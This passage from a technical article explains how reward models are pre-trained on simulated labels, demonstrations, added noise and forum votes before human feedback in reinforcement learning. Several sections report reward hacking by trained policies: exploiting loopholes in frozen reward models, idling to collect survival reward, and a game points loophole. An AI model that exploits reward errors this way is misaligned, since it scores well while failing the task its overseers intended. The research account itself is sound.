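# Pre-training reward models on simulated and offline data before human feedback

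## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what labels cost

Reward model pre-training is a machine-learning technique meant to reduce the number of human judgements needed to teach an AI system what people want. A reward model is a neural network that scores behaviour. Developers usually train it on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better, then train the AI system to behave in ways that score higher. Collecting these judgements takes time and money, so since 2017 researchers have looked for other data to train the reward model on first, such as comparisons that a program computes in a simulator, recordings of failed robot runs, votes on internet forums, or the outputs of language models.

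The technique is used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The system's policy is the rule or network that chooses its actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions a policy produces or, for a language model, an answer to a prompt. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. The reward is easy to write down in chess, where a game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, but nobody has a formula for how well a table has been cleaned. A formula that is nearly right can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. People can instead judge which of two attempts looks better, so nobody has to write a formula.

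### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop that most later work follows. The loop consists of three processes that run in parallel. In the first, the policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its total score from the current reward model. The second takes pairs of segments, each one or two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equally good, or marks them as impossible to compare, in which case the pair is discarded. Each recorded choice is a preference label. The third process refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far, and the policy continues training on the new scores. In the experiments, people judged less than one per cent of what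 the policy did.

To learn from choices, the reward model has to predict them. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the score it gives to action $a$ in state $s$. For two segments A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A,a_t^A)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A,a_t^A)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s_t^B,a_t^B)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Here the gap between the two segments' total scores gives the chance that a person picks one over the other. Training then adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss

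$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{(A,B,\mu)}\big[\mu(A)\log P(A\succ B)+\mu(B)\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

where $\mu(A)$ is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B, and a tie puts one half on each.

In a simple example, a person compares two segments, A and B, of three steps each. The reward model scores the steps of A at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and those of B at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0, so the totals are 1.5 and 0.5. A gap of 1 gives $P(A\succ B)=1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$. If the person picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$. If the person picks B, it is $-\ln 0.27\approx 1.31$, and the correction to the gap is also larger, by a ratio of 0.73 to 0.27. The model therefore changes less when it gave the person's answer a high probability, so a reward model that already predicts most of people's choices gains little from more labels of the same sort. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person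 answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and limits the effect of a careless click.

Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises the total of a segment with $k$ steps by $kc$. If both segments have $k$ steps, the factor $e^{kc}$ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. With 10 added to each step, the totals in the example become 31.5 and 30.5, but the gap is still 1 and the prediction is still 0.73. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero for this reason, noting that the position of the rewards is "underdetermined". Comparing a three-step segment with a two-step one would reveal the constant, because adding 10 to each step would raise their totals by 30 and 20. The undetermined zero point can do harm where an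 episode may end early, because a small bonus on every step gives a policy a reason to prolong the episode. It can also matter in pre-training if a researcher first trains the model on absolute scores and then fine-tunes it on equal-length comparisons, which give no signal for correcting a misplaced zero.

Comparisons show how far apart two rewards are only if labellers sometimes err. If people pick segment A over segment B 73 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the reward gap at 1. If they pick A every time, the gap could be 5 or 500. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that faultless comparisons reveal only the order of segments, while comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise also reveal how far apart their rewards are. The proof assumes unlimited data and noise of exactly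 that form, neither of which real labellers provide.

### The price of a label

Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per label. Computing for the same training run cost about 25 dollars.

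Text takes longer to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models for language, reports that each pair of answers took between ten seconds and five minutes to judge and cost 10 to 70 cents. Its annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure of $1.30 a pair, calculated by dividing the crowdworker bill for an earlier dataset by the number of examples in it. In the same study, a pair written by one language model and labelled by another cost one to two cents.

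Buying all the labels at the start does not solve the problem either, because the policy changes as it trains and produces behaviour that the early labels did not cover. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

### Simulated teachers

Researchers comparing ten methods on six tasks cannot hire people for every run, so most use a program instead. This program, called a simulated teacher, has access to the true reward, a formula written by the benchmark task's designers and hidden from the policy. Given two segments, it adds up the true reward of each and labels the one with the higher total as better. If segment A earns true rewards of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2 (total 1.4) and segment B earns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 (total 1.3), the teacher labels A as better, however small the margin. Papers also call it a scripted teacher, synthetic labeller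 or oracle, and Christiano and colleagues already used one alongside their human labellers.

People don't always label according to this ideal. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with simulated teachers that depart from it in five ways. One chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and one flips a label one time in ten. Others skip pairs in which both segments are poor, declare near-equal segments a tie, or give more weight to the end of a clip. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step after it, A in the example comes to 1.19 and B to 1.22, which reverses the label in favor of B. The two learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested coped fairly well with skips and ties, but often did poorly when some of the labels were wrong.

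Researchers can use a simulated teacher to stand in for people when testing a method, and also to supply labels for pre-training. If both uses rely on the same reward formula, the pre-training labels agree by construction with the labels that stand in for human feedback.

### Pre-train, fine-tune, train the policy

Reward model pre-training adds a stage before the feedback loop. Researchers first train the reward model on data that needs no new human labels for the task. This can include existing human judgements, such as old forum votes, which people made for other reasons and which add no labelling cost. Researchers then fine-tune the model on human labels and train the policy on its scores. With robots, these last two stages usually alternate. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, pre-trained the reward model, let the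 policy act for a while to produce new behaviour to judge, and then began the usual round of feedback and policy training.

Several other ways of saving labels resemble reward model pre-training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from one of these, initialisation, in which developers start the reward model from the weights of a network trained for a related purpose, typically a language model that predicts the next word. Such a network has learned a good deal about text before anyone trains it to rank two answers.

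In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) pre-trained the policy but not the reward model, which started from random weights. An untrained policy moves erratically, so a person comparing two clips of it has little basis for preferring one. For the first 10,000 steps, the researchers rewarded the policy for novelty, with a reward that grew with the distance from its current state to the nearest states it had already visited. They began asking the teacher to compare clips only afterwards, when the clips showed a variety of movements. Whenever the reward model changed, they also rescored all of the policy's stored experience to keep old data usable. In three simulated locomotion tasks, policies trained with 1,400 labels from a simulated teacher matched ones trained on the true reward. The researchers also gave some labels themselves. Fifty were enough to teach a backflip, and 200 were enough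 to teach natural walking to a simulated walker that had earned top scores under the benchmark's own reward while using only one leg. PEBBLE reduces the number of labels needed by improving the questions, so it can be combined with a pre-trained reward model.

Pseudo-labelling begins later, once some human labels exist. A pseudo-label is one that a rule or a model assigns instead of a person. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) took a reward model partway through its training on labels, had it predict the winner in unlabelled pairs from the policy's past experience, and trained it further on the predictions whose probability exceeded 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 means that the two segments' total predicted rewards differ by about 4.6. *SURF* also cropped labelled segments to make extra examples with the same label, keeping both crops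 in a pair equally long because the formula compares sums. On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, it needed 400 labels from a simulated teacher to match training on the true reward, while PEBBLE alone needed 2,500. On a walking task, its advantage over PEBBLE was greatest with only 50 or 100 labels.

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) did something similar for language models. They trained a base model on half of a human-labelled dataset, then sampled 64 answers from the policy for each further prompt and added the answers the base model ranked best and worst as a new labelled pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, this raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels from 70.9 to 72.5 per cent. Sampling only two answers per prompt lowered it to 70.2 per cent, because the base model then had to rank answers of similar quality and its mistakes became training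 data. The gain from 64 answers was at least as large as the gain from adding the other half of the human labels. This gain still depends on the first half of the labels, and it was smaller where the base model was less accurate.

With AI feedback, a language model can judge every pair in place of a person, so no human labels are needed. Pace and colleagues describe this as pseudo-labelling with an empty set of initial labels. The main weakness is bias, which *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines as any difference between the AI's probability of preferring an answer and people's. Buying more AI labels averages out random error but does not reduce this bias. AI labels can also be used for pre-training, and fine-tuning on human labels afterwards may correct the bias.

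### Measuring what pre-training saves

A method is more label-efficient if it needs fewer human labels to reach a given level of performance. For robots and games, *B-Pref* (Lee et al.) measures performance as the policy's average true reward divided by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward. Work on language models more often uses accuracy on held-out human labels, or the share of answers that a judge prefers to a reference answer.

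Savings can take three forms. The first is the ratio of labels needed to reach the same performance, such as SURF's 400 against 2,500, about one to six. The second is the gain at a fixed feedback budget, which is the number of labels a method may request. Muslimani and Taylor gave all the methods they tested on each task the same budget and compared their performance. The third is the difference that remains once labels are plentiful.

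An invented example shows how far these can diverge. The figures are performance as a percentage of what training on the true reward achieves.

| Human labels | Without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 50 |
| 200 | 35 | 60 |
| 400 | 50 | 66 |
| 800 | 70 | 70 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 73 |
| 3,200 | 85 | 74 |

Pre-training cuts the number of labels needed to reach 50 per cent from 400 to 100. It saves no labels at a threshold of 70 per cent, and the pre-trained model never reaches 80. With 100 labels, pre-training improves performance by 30 points, but with 3,200 it lowers performance by 11. Comparing methods by the ratio of labels they need can also make a small gain look large. Where a learning curve is nearly flat, a method may need a quarter of the labels to reach the same level but be only one point ahead for any given number of labels.

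Banerjee and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they compared AI labels with human ones at equal cost. They trained policies directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Up to 1,000 dollars, AI labels did at least as well as every human source. Most of their benefit came in the first few hundred dollars, after which performance levelled off or fell. At 13,000 dollars, which buys 10,000 human-labelled pairs, human labels beat the best AI result on helpfulness for two of the three language models tested, and on summarisation for none. A team with 400 dollars and a team with 13,000 could therefore reasonably disagree about which labels are better for helpfulness. One model's win rate on summaries fell from 41 to 20 per cent after 230 human-labelled pairs and took about 6,000 to recover. A language model judged the outputs, though on a sample of 50 comparisons per task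 it agreed with two of the researchers roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

Two questions recur in research on these methods: how many human labels pre-training saves, and whether the pre-training labels agree with the judgements people would give. The first is much easier to study because a simulated teacher can provide the labels for a whole learning curve overnight, but this means that SURF's sixfold saving is in simulated labels rather than human ones. Muslimani and Taylor cite earlier evidence that preference-learning methods can perform differently under simulated and human feedback, and they also tested their own method with 16 people.

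## The first labels made without people, 2017 to 2020

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated labels on eight simulated robot tasks. People gave 700 labels on each task, while a simulated teacher gave 350, 700 or 1,400 in separate runs. Policies trained with 700 labels performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Human labels were usually between 50% and 100% as effective as simulated ones, depending on the task. These ratios are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results average five, and because one of the researchers did the labelling on two of the tasks.

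On Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot learns to run, human labels worked clearly better than simulated ones. Contractors were instructed to prefer whichever robot stood upright, and to compare speed only if both or neither did. The simulated labels followed the benchmark's own reward, which also includes a bonus for staying upright but guided the policy less well than the contractors' choices.

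The researchers repeated the comparison on seven Atari video games, which are standard test tasks. Policies trained with 5,500 human labels mostly did as well as those trained with 5,500 simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained with 3,300 simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on narrow parts of the policy's progress. In the racing game Enduro, policies trained with human labels did better than those trained on the true reward, which is the game's own score. An untrained driver rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas people gave credit for any progress towards passing one.

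### Labels collected only at the start

In the standard set-up for the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels compared segments from an untrained policy. The rest arrived during training, at a rate proportional to $2\times10^6/(T+2\times10^6)$ after $T$ frames, so the rate halved by two million frames and fell to a tenth by 18 million. On Atari, the first 500 labels came from an untrained policy, and the reward model trained on them for 200 passes before the policy began to learn. The researchers wanted to keep the policy from learning bad behaviour from an untrained reward model and never recovering. This short first stage of reward model training used labels requested for the task, so it did not reduce the number needed.

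Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the simulated labels at the start, on early behaviour, and none afterwards. The resulting policies did poorly. In Pong, a tennis game with two paddles, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

A likely explanation is that an untrained paddle misses most balls, so early segments contain many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model can predict nearly all the labels on these segments by learning that a missed ball is bad. Once the policy stops missing, it reaches states unlike those in the reward model's training data (distribution shift), and training then steers it towards states that the reward model mistakenly scores high. More labels from the same early policy would not help much, since they would cover the same situations. Any data gathered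 before the policy trains, including reward model pre-training data, has this limitation.

In the ordinary Atari runs, the researchers countered the drift in behaviour by training the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels. This keeps the model up to date, but it would also discard any pre-training data after a few thousand new labels.

### Ranking demonstrations above the policy

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, made extra labels from an expert game tester's recordings of between three and nine episodes of each of nine games. The researchers first trained a policy to imitate the recordings, then ran it and kept the resulting trajectories. They drew $k$ pairs of segments, each segment about 1.7 seconds long, from these trajectories and asked the annotator to label the pairs. The program also paired each of the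 $2k$ segments with a random one from the expert's recordings and marked the expert's segment as preferred, which gave $2k$ further pairs that nobody had judged.

On the full schedule, $k$ was 500, so the reward model started with 500 requested labels and 1,000 pseudo-labels. The annotator supplied another 6,300 labels over the rest of training. By the end, pseudo-labels made up about 13 per cent of the total. The reward model trained on both kinds together, without a separate first stage for the pseudo-labels.

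Some of these pseudo-labels must be wrong. The expert may spend a 1.7-second segment waiting while the weaker policy scores a point, and the rule still labels the expert's segment as better. The rule works if the expert's segments are better on average and the errors don't all bias the reward model in the same way.

The researchers ran each set-up three times with budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 requested labels. These labels nearly always came from a simulated teacher. The table gives scores for the full budget with pseudo-labels and, for comparison, the expert's average and the score of the same learning algorithm trained on the game's true reward. The last column gives the effect of adding pseudo-labels to a run that already used demonstrations and requested labels.

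| Game | Expert's average | With pseudo-labels | Trained on true reward | Effect of pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | No clear difference |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | Harmful |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | No clear difference |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | Helpful |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | Helpful |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | No clear difference |
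| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | Helpful |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | No clear difference |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | No clear difference |

The three games that gained are hard to explore, and a policy can play for a long time without scoring. The effect was most striking in Private Eye, a detective game, where adding requested labels to the demonstrations made the policy much worse than imitating the expert alone, unless the pseudo-labels were also present. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, most pairs of segments contain no points, so the simulated teacher labels them a tie and the reward model learns little. A pseudo-label always marks one segment as better, which probably explains much of the gain.

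In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong players knock a tunnel through the wall so the ball breaks many bricks from behind, but the expert in these recordings never did this. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the harm to the poor quality of the demonstrations. Pseudo-labels of this kind train the reward model to prefer the expert's play even when a better strategy exists.

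Using demonstrations and pseudo-labels together greatly reduced the labelling needed. Relative to the best score achieved on each game, the worst result with both and 3,400 requested labels was better than the median result with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. At the researchers' assumed rate of 750 labels an hour, the additional 3,400 labels would have taken four and a half hours. The demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes of play per game, but they required someone who already played well. Most of the reduction may come from the demonstrations themselves, which also trained the policy directly.

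The researchers never tested the pseudo-labels in runs with human annotators. Their runs with human labels used only demonstrations alongside them, and did clearly worse than runs with simulated labels on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only on Beamrider. Annotators made mistakes on 5 to 10 per cent of pairs, which mattered little in most games. The annotators' attempts to coach the policy did more damage. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. A similar departure from the benchmark's reward had helped on Ant.

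Two other ways of reducing the number of labels needed helped little. Initialising the reward model with layers from a network trained to recognise photographs slightly reduced the labels needed on a few games. Also training the reward model on unlabelled game frames, using a standard semi-supervised method, made hardly any difference and destabilised training.

### Freezing the reward model

To test how good the learned rewards were, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best full-budget run on each game, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a reward that no longer changes might be expected to make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse because it exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward kept rising while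 the game score collapsed.

The original policies could have found the same loopholes, but a policy that exploits one soon repeats the exploit throughout its trajectories. Some segments showing the exploit then go to the annotator, who marks them down, and the next update to the reward model closes the loophole. The researchers saw such exploits temporarily lower scores during normal training, but reward hacking persisted only when they froze the reward model.

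These reward models had learned from labels collected throughout a training run, so poor early data cannot be the only cause. A new policy plays the game differently and encounters errors in the reward model that the first policy never exposed. A pre-trained reward model that receives no further labels is equally vulnerable, however well it predicts the comparisons it learned from. Fine-tuning is therefore needed both to adapt the model to the task and to correct errors as the policy begins to exploit them.

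### Learning from ranked trajectories

The rule that demonstrations are better than the policy's behaviour gives only two levels of quality. With more levels, a reward model can learn how behaviour improves from one level to the next, and may recognise behaviour better than any it has seen. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) calls its version of this idea trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX).

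T-REX starts from a handful of trajectories ranked from worst to best. Twelve trajectories give only $12\times11/2=66$ pairs, too few to train a network on images, so the method compares short segments instead. It crops a segment of equal length from each of two trajectories and labels the one from the higher-ranked trajectory as better. For most Atari games, the researchers made 6,000 such pairs, with segments 50 to 100 observations long. They also required the segment from the higher-ranked trajectory to start no earlier in the game than the other segment. This avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the late stage of a bad one, and encourages the reward to rise as the game progresses. The reward model trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the policy then trains on the finished reward model without further feedback.

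The main Atari test used twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained policies, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of eight games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the new policy averaged 221; in Enduro, the scores were 84 and 587. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0. The T-REX results are from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. The Pong reward model learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner or loser, much like the endless volleys of 2017.

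Brown and colleagues contrasted their 66 comparisons with the 3,400 labels that Ibarz and colleagues used. On the seven games that both groups tried, T-REX scored higher on Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest and lower on the other four. T-REX used far fewer labels, but the two methods also used different learning algorithms and demonstrations of very different quality. Its comparisons also covered whole games, which take far longer to watch than the other group's clips of under two seconds.

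T-REX does not need perfect rankings. When the researchers randomly swapped neighbouring trajectories in the ranking for Hopper, a one-legged robot, T-REX coped with errors in up to about 15 per cent of pairs. They also asked crowdworkers to compare the Atari demonstrations, collecting six labels per pair and using the most common answer. These answers matched the true scores for 59 per cent of pairs on Enduro, the lowest rate, and 88 per cent on Breakout, the highest. With these labels, T-REX scored almost nothing on Enduro but still beat the best demonstration on five of eight games, including Beam Rider, where only 63 per cent of the pairs were right.

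In a further test on robot tasks, the researchers ranked the trajectories without a judge, using the order in which the demonstrator produced them, on the assumption that a learner improves with practice. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, this worked about as well as the true ranking. With the best set of demonstrations, the policy covered a distance of 155, compared with 143 under the true ranking and 90 for the best demonstration. On Ant it did very badly. The policy covered 1.3, compared with only 7.3 under the true ranking and 55 for the best demonstration. The test was somewhat favourable to the method because the learner had trained on the true reward, so the order of its attempts carried information about that reward. Recordings of a person practising would carry the same sort of information, but people improve less steadily.

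### Rankings from added noise

Later the same year, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the ranked demonstrations as well. Their method, D-REX, produces worse behaviour on purpose and takes the ranking from how it was produced:

1. Train a policy to imitate a few unranked demonstrations.
2. Choose a series of noise levels. At noise level $\epsilon$, the policy takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise acts as trained.
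3. Record several trajectories at each level.
4. For any two trajectories from different levels, label the one with less noise as better.
5. Train a reward model on these labels as in T-REX, then train a new policy on its scores.

For Atari, the researchers used ten demonstrations and noise levels of 2, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, with 20 trajectories at each level. Those 100 trajectories give 4,000 ranked pairs, and the researchers cropped 40,000 pairs of segments from them. For the robot tasks, they used a single demonstration and 20 noise levels, and discarded pairs whose levels differed by less than 30 percentage points because the less noisy trajectory in such a pair is often no better.

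D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. The return rose from 188 to 973 on HalfCheetah and from 59 to 95 on Breakout. On Q*bert it rose from 850 to 22,544 because the policy found a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. The exception was Pong, where the best demonstration won by 14 points and D-REX lost by 9.5 on average.

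Many of these games last longer when the player does well, so a reward model could succeed merely by rewarding the policy for staying alive. To check this, Brown and colleagues trained policies with a reward of 1 for every step. D-REX did better than this constant reward on every Atari game except Pong. On Enduro and Seaquest, where doing nothing can prolong the game indefinitely, the policies trained with the constant reward scored 0 or 1.

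D-REX trains its reward model entirely on pseudo-labels instead of human preference labels, and does not fine-tune it on human labels afterward.

### When more noise does not mean worse behaviour

D-REX depends on performance falling as noise rises. Brown and colleagues give an argument for this based on how often the policy makes a mistake. Suppose there are $n$ possible actions, one of them best, and the imitation policy picks the best one with probability $\beta$. With noise $\epsilon$, the probability of a mistake is

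$$p_\epsilon=(1-\beta)(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The first term covers the steps where the policy chooses the action, and the second covers the steps where the action is random. As $\epsilon$ grows, $p_\epsilon$ changes at the rate $\beta-1/n$, so noise causes more mistakes only if the policy picks the best action more often than chance. This assumes that $\beta$ is the same in every state, but a policy can be good in most states and very bad in a few important ones.

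A hypothetical game of Breakout shows what can go wrong. The player has five balls and four actions: left, right, stay and launch. While a ball is in play, the imitation policy picks the best action 90 per cent of the time. After losing a ball, it always stays still, because the demonstrations contained few frames without a ball. Adding 25 per cent noise raises the share of mistakes during play from 10 to 26 per cent. With no ball on the screen, the noise lowers that share from 100 to 94 per cent, so the policy eventually launches the next ball, which it would never do without noise.

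Without noise, the policy breaks 8 bricks in 150 steps, loses its first ball, and stands still for the remaining 850 steps. At 25 per cent noise, it launches a new ball with probability $0.25\times\tfrac14\approx0.06$ on each step, so it waits 16 steps on average. It breaks only 3 bricks per ball, but it uses all five balls and breaks 15. A fully random player breaks 2 in total. The true order from best to worst is therefore 25 per cent noise, no noise, fully random. D-REX ranks the noise-free trajectory above the one with 25 per cent noise, so one of the three pairs has a false label.

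Most segments cropped from the noise-free trajectory show an idle paddle and no ball, yet D-REX labels them as better than segments of actual play. A reward model trained on enough such pairs gives idle screens a high score, and a policy can then collect reward by never launching the ball. The test of T-REX with 15 per cent of pairs wrong is weak evidence that the reward model would tolerate these errors, because that test swapped neighbouring trajectories at random. In this example, every noise-free trajectory gets stuck in the same way, so the errors all favour idle screens and recording more trajectories does not average them out.

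Brown and colleagues found that imitation policies without noise often got stuck in Atari games such as Breakout, so they set the lowest noise level at 2 per cent instead of zero. They also found that the reward model often gave a small positive reward for just staying alive, and that some policies sat at the start screen to collect it. To prevent this, they added four recordings of a player doing nothing for 500 steps and ranked them below everything else. This worked, but it relied on the researchers' own judgement about the task, which the noise could not provide. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which learns from demonstrators of mixed skill, avoids assuming that more noise means worse performance because this may not hold in more complex tasks. It also criticises T-REX and D-REX for training the policy on a fixed reward, which can lead to distribution shift.

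### From noise levels to scores

Even a correct ranking leaves out how much worse one trajectory is than another. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, showed what this does to D-REX with three trajectories, ranked in order of increasing noise, whose total predicted rewards are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. If $r_1$ and $r_3$ stay fixed, the part of the loss that depends on $r_2$ is

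$$\log\big(1+e^{r_2-r_1}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{r_3-r_2}\big)$$

The first term pushes $r_2$ down and the second pushes it up with equal strength, so the loss is smallest at the midpoint, $r_2=(r_1+r_3)/2$. If the best trajectory totals 10 and the worst totals 0, the middle one gets 5, whether its noise level was 50 per cent or 1 per cent. In practice the network can't set each total freely, because similar states must get similar rewards, but the loss still pulls $r_2$ towards the midpoint.

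The researchers then measured how performance actually falls as noise increases. They trained policies on five Atari games and five robot tasks and added noise in steps. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then dropping steeply, then levelling off. The noise level at which it dropped varied with the task and the policy.

Their method, self-supervised reward regression, estimates this curve without the true reward. It first trains an initial policy and an initial reward model together on the demonstrations, with the reward model learning to tell the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour and the policy learning to score higher. It then adds noise to the policy, records trajectories and scores each with the initial reward model. These scores are unreliable one by one, so the method fits a smooth curve through them:

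$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\eta-x_0))}+y_0$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise level, $x_0$ is the position of the drop, $k$ sets its steepness and direction, and $c$ and $y_0$ set the curve's height and floor. Finally, the method trains a new reward model so that the total reward of each trajectory matches the curve at its noise level. The pseudo-labels are now numbers instead of comparisons. If performance has already collapsed at 40 per cent noise, trajectories at 50 and 100 per cent noise get almost the same target.

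The initial reward model learns mostly from behaviour close to that of the current policy, so it may misjudge very noisy trajectories. Chen and colleagues therefore also added noise to the policy while training that model. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, the final rewards had correlations of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97 with the true reward, against 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX. Policies trained on these rewards earned returns of 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944, against 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. For both methods, however, the researchers trained the policy on whichever of five reward models correlated best with the true reward, which is impossible on a task whose true reward is unknown.

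They also taught a real robot arm to hit a topspin shot in table tennis, using five mediocre demonstrations in which a person guided the arm. The learned shot returned the ball 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations, with 40 per cent more topspin by the researchers' measure. It succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the initial policy.

The fitted curve can only rise or only fall, so it cannot represent performance in Breakout, which improves with a little noise and then declines. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) pointed out in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* that noise also produces a limited range of bad behaviour. A robot that runs backwards does worse than one that acts at random and stays roughly where it is, but adding noise to a forward runner is unlikely ever to make it run backwards. Noise also matters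 much less while a robot is idle than in the middle of a manoeuvre, so two trajectories with the same noise level can differ widely in quality.

In that follow-up, Chen and colleagues made policies worse without noise by using fewer demonstrations, smaller networks, or a penalty that pushed most of the network's weights towards zero. On HalfCheetah, the penalty gave a return of 8,022, nearly three times the return with noise. On Ant, all three methods ended below the average demonstration. The rankings they produced could also be false. In one case, policies trained with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, while one trained with a penalty of 10 acted at random.

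## Votes on public forums as a first stage of training, 2021 to 2026

Brown, Chen and their colleagues needed rules about rank and noise because nobody had compared most of the trajectories they used. For text, people have already made millions of comparisons. Readers of question-and-answer sites vote for answers they find useful, Wikipedia editors undo vandalism, and chatbot users complain when an answer is wrong. But people make these judgements for purposes other than training a reward model, such as steering later readers to a good answer or getting their own code to run. Developers therefore cannot control the standard behind each judgement, and a vote for a clever proof on a mathematics site may be a poor guide to which chatbot reply a user would prefer.

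### Turning votes and edits into pairs

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced this stage in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and called it preference model pre-training. They first trained language models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 400 billion tokens of ordinary text and code. They then trained each model on millions of comparisons from public websites, and finally fine-tuned it on the much smaller set of comparisons for a particular task. The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

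Most of the comparisons came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites about programming, mathematics and many other subjects. The researchers gave each answer a score of $\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with negative votes scored −1. For each question, they sampled two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. For example, an accepted answer with 11 upvotes scores 5 and can be paired with an unaccepted answer with 8 upvotes, which scores 3. Unaccepted answers with 5 and 6 upvotes both score 3, so they cannot be paired. The logarithm excludes pairs of popular answers with similar vote counts but keeps the difference between no votes and one. This procedure gave 5.8 million training pairs.

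The researchers paired Reddit threads that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They took 1.1 million pairs from a list of subforums they considered good, leaving out one subforum where users judge each other's conduct because it overlapped with a later test. They also looked for Wikipedia edits whose notes mentioned reverting suspected vandalism, and labelled the restored section as better than the vandalised one. This gave another 1.4 million pairs.

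### Tags instead of a ranking

The obvious approach is to apply the Bradley–Terry loss directly to each pair of a better text A and a worse text B. Askell and colleagues call this ranked pre-training, because many such pairs together place all texts on a single scale. They got better results by adding tags and splitting each pair into two comparisons:

- "GOOD: A" should score higher than "BAD: A".
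- "BAD: B" should score higher than "GOOD: B".

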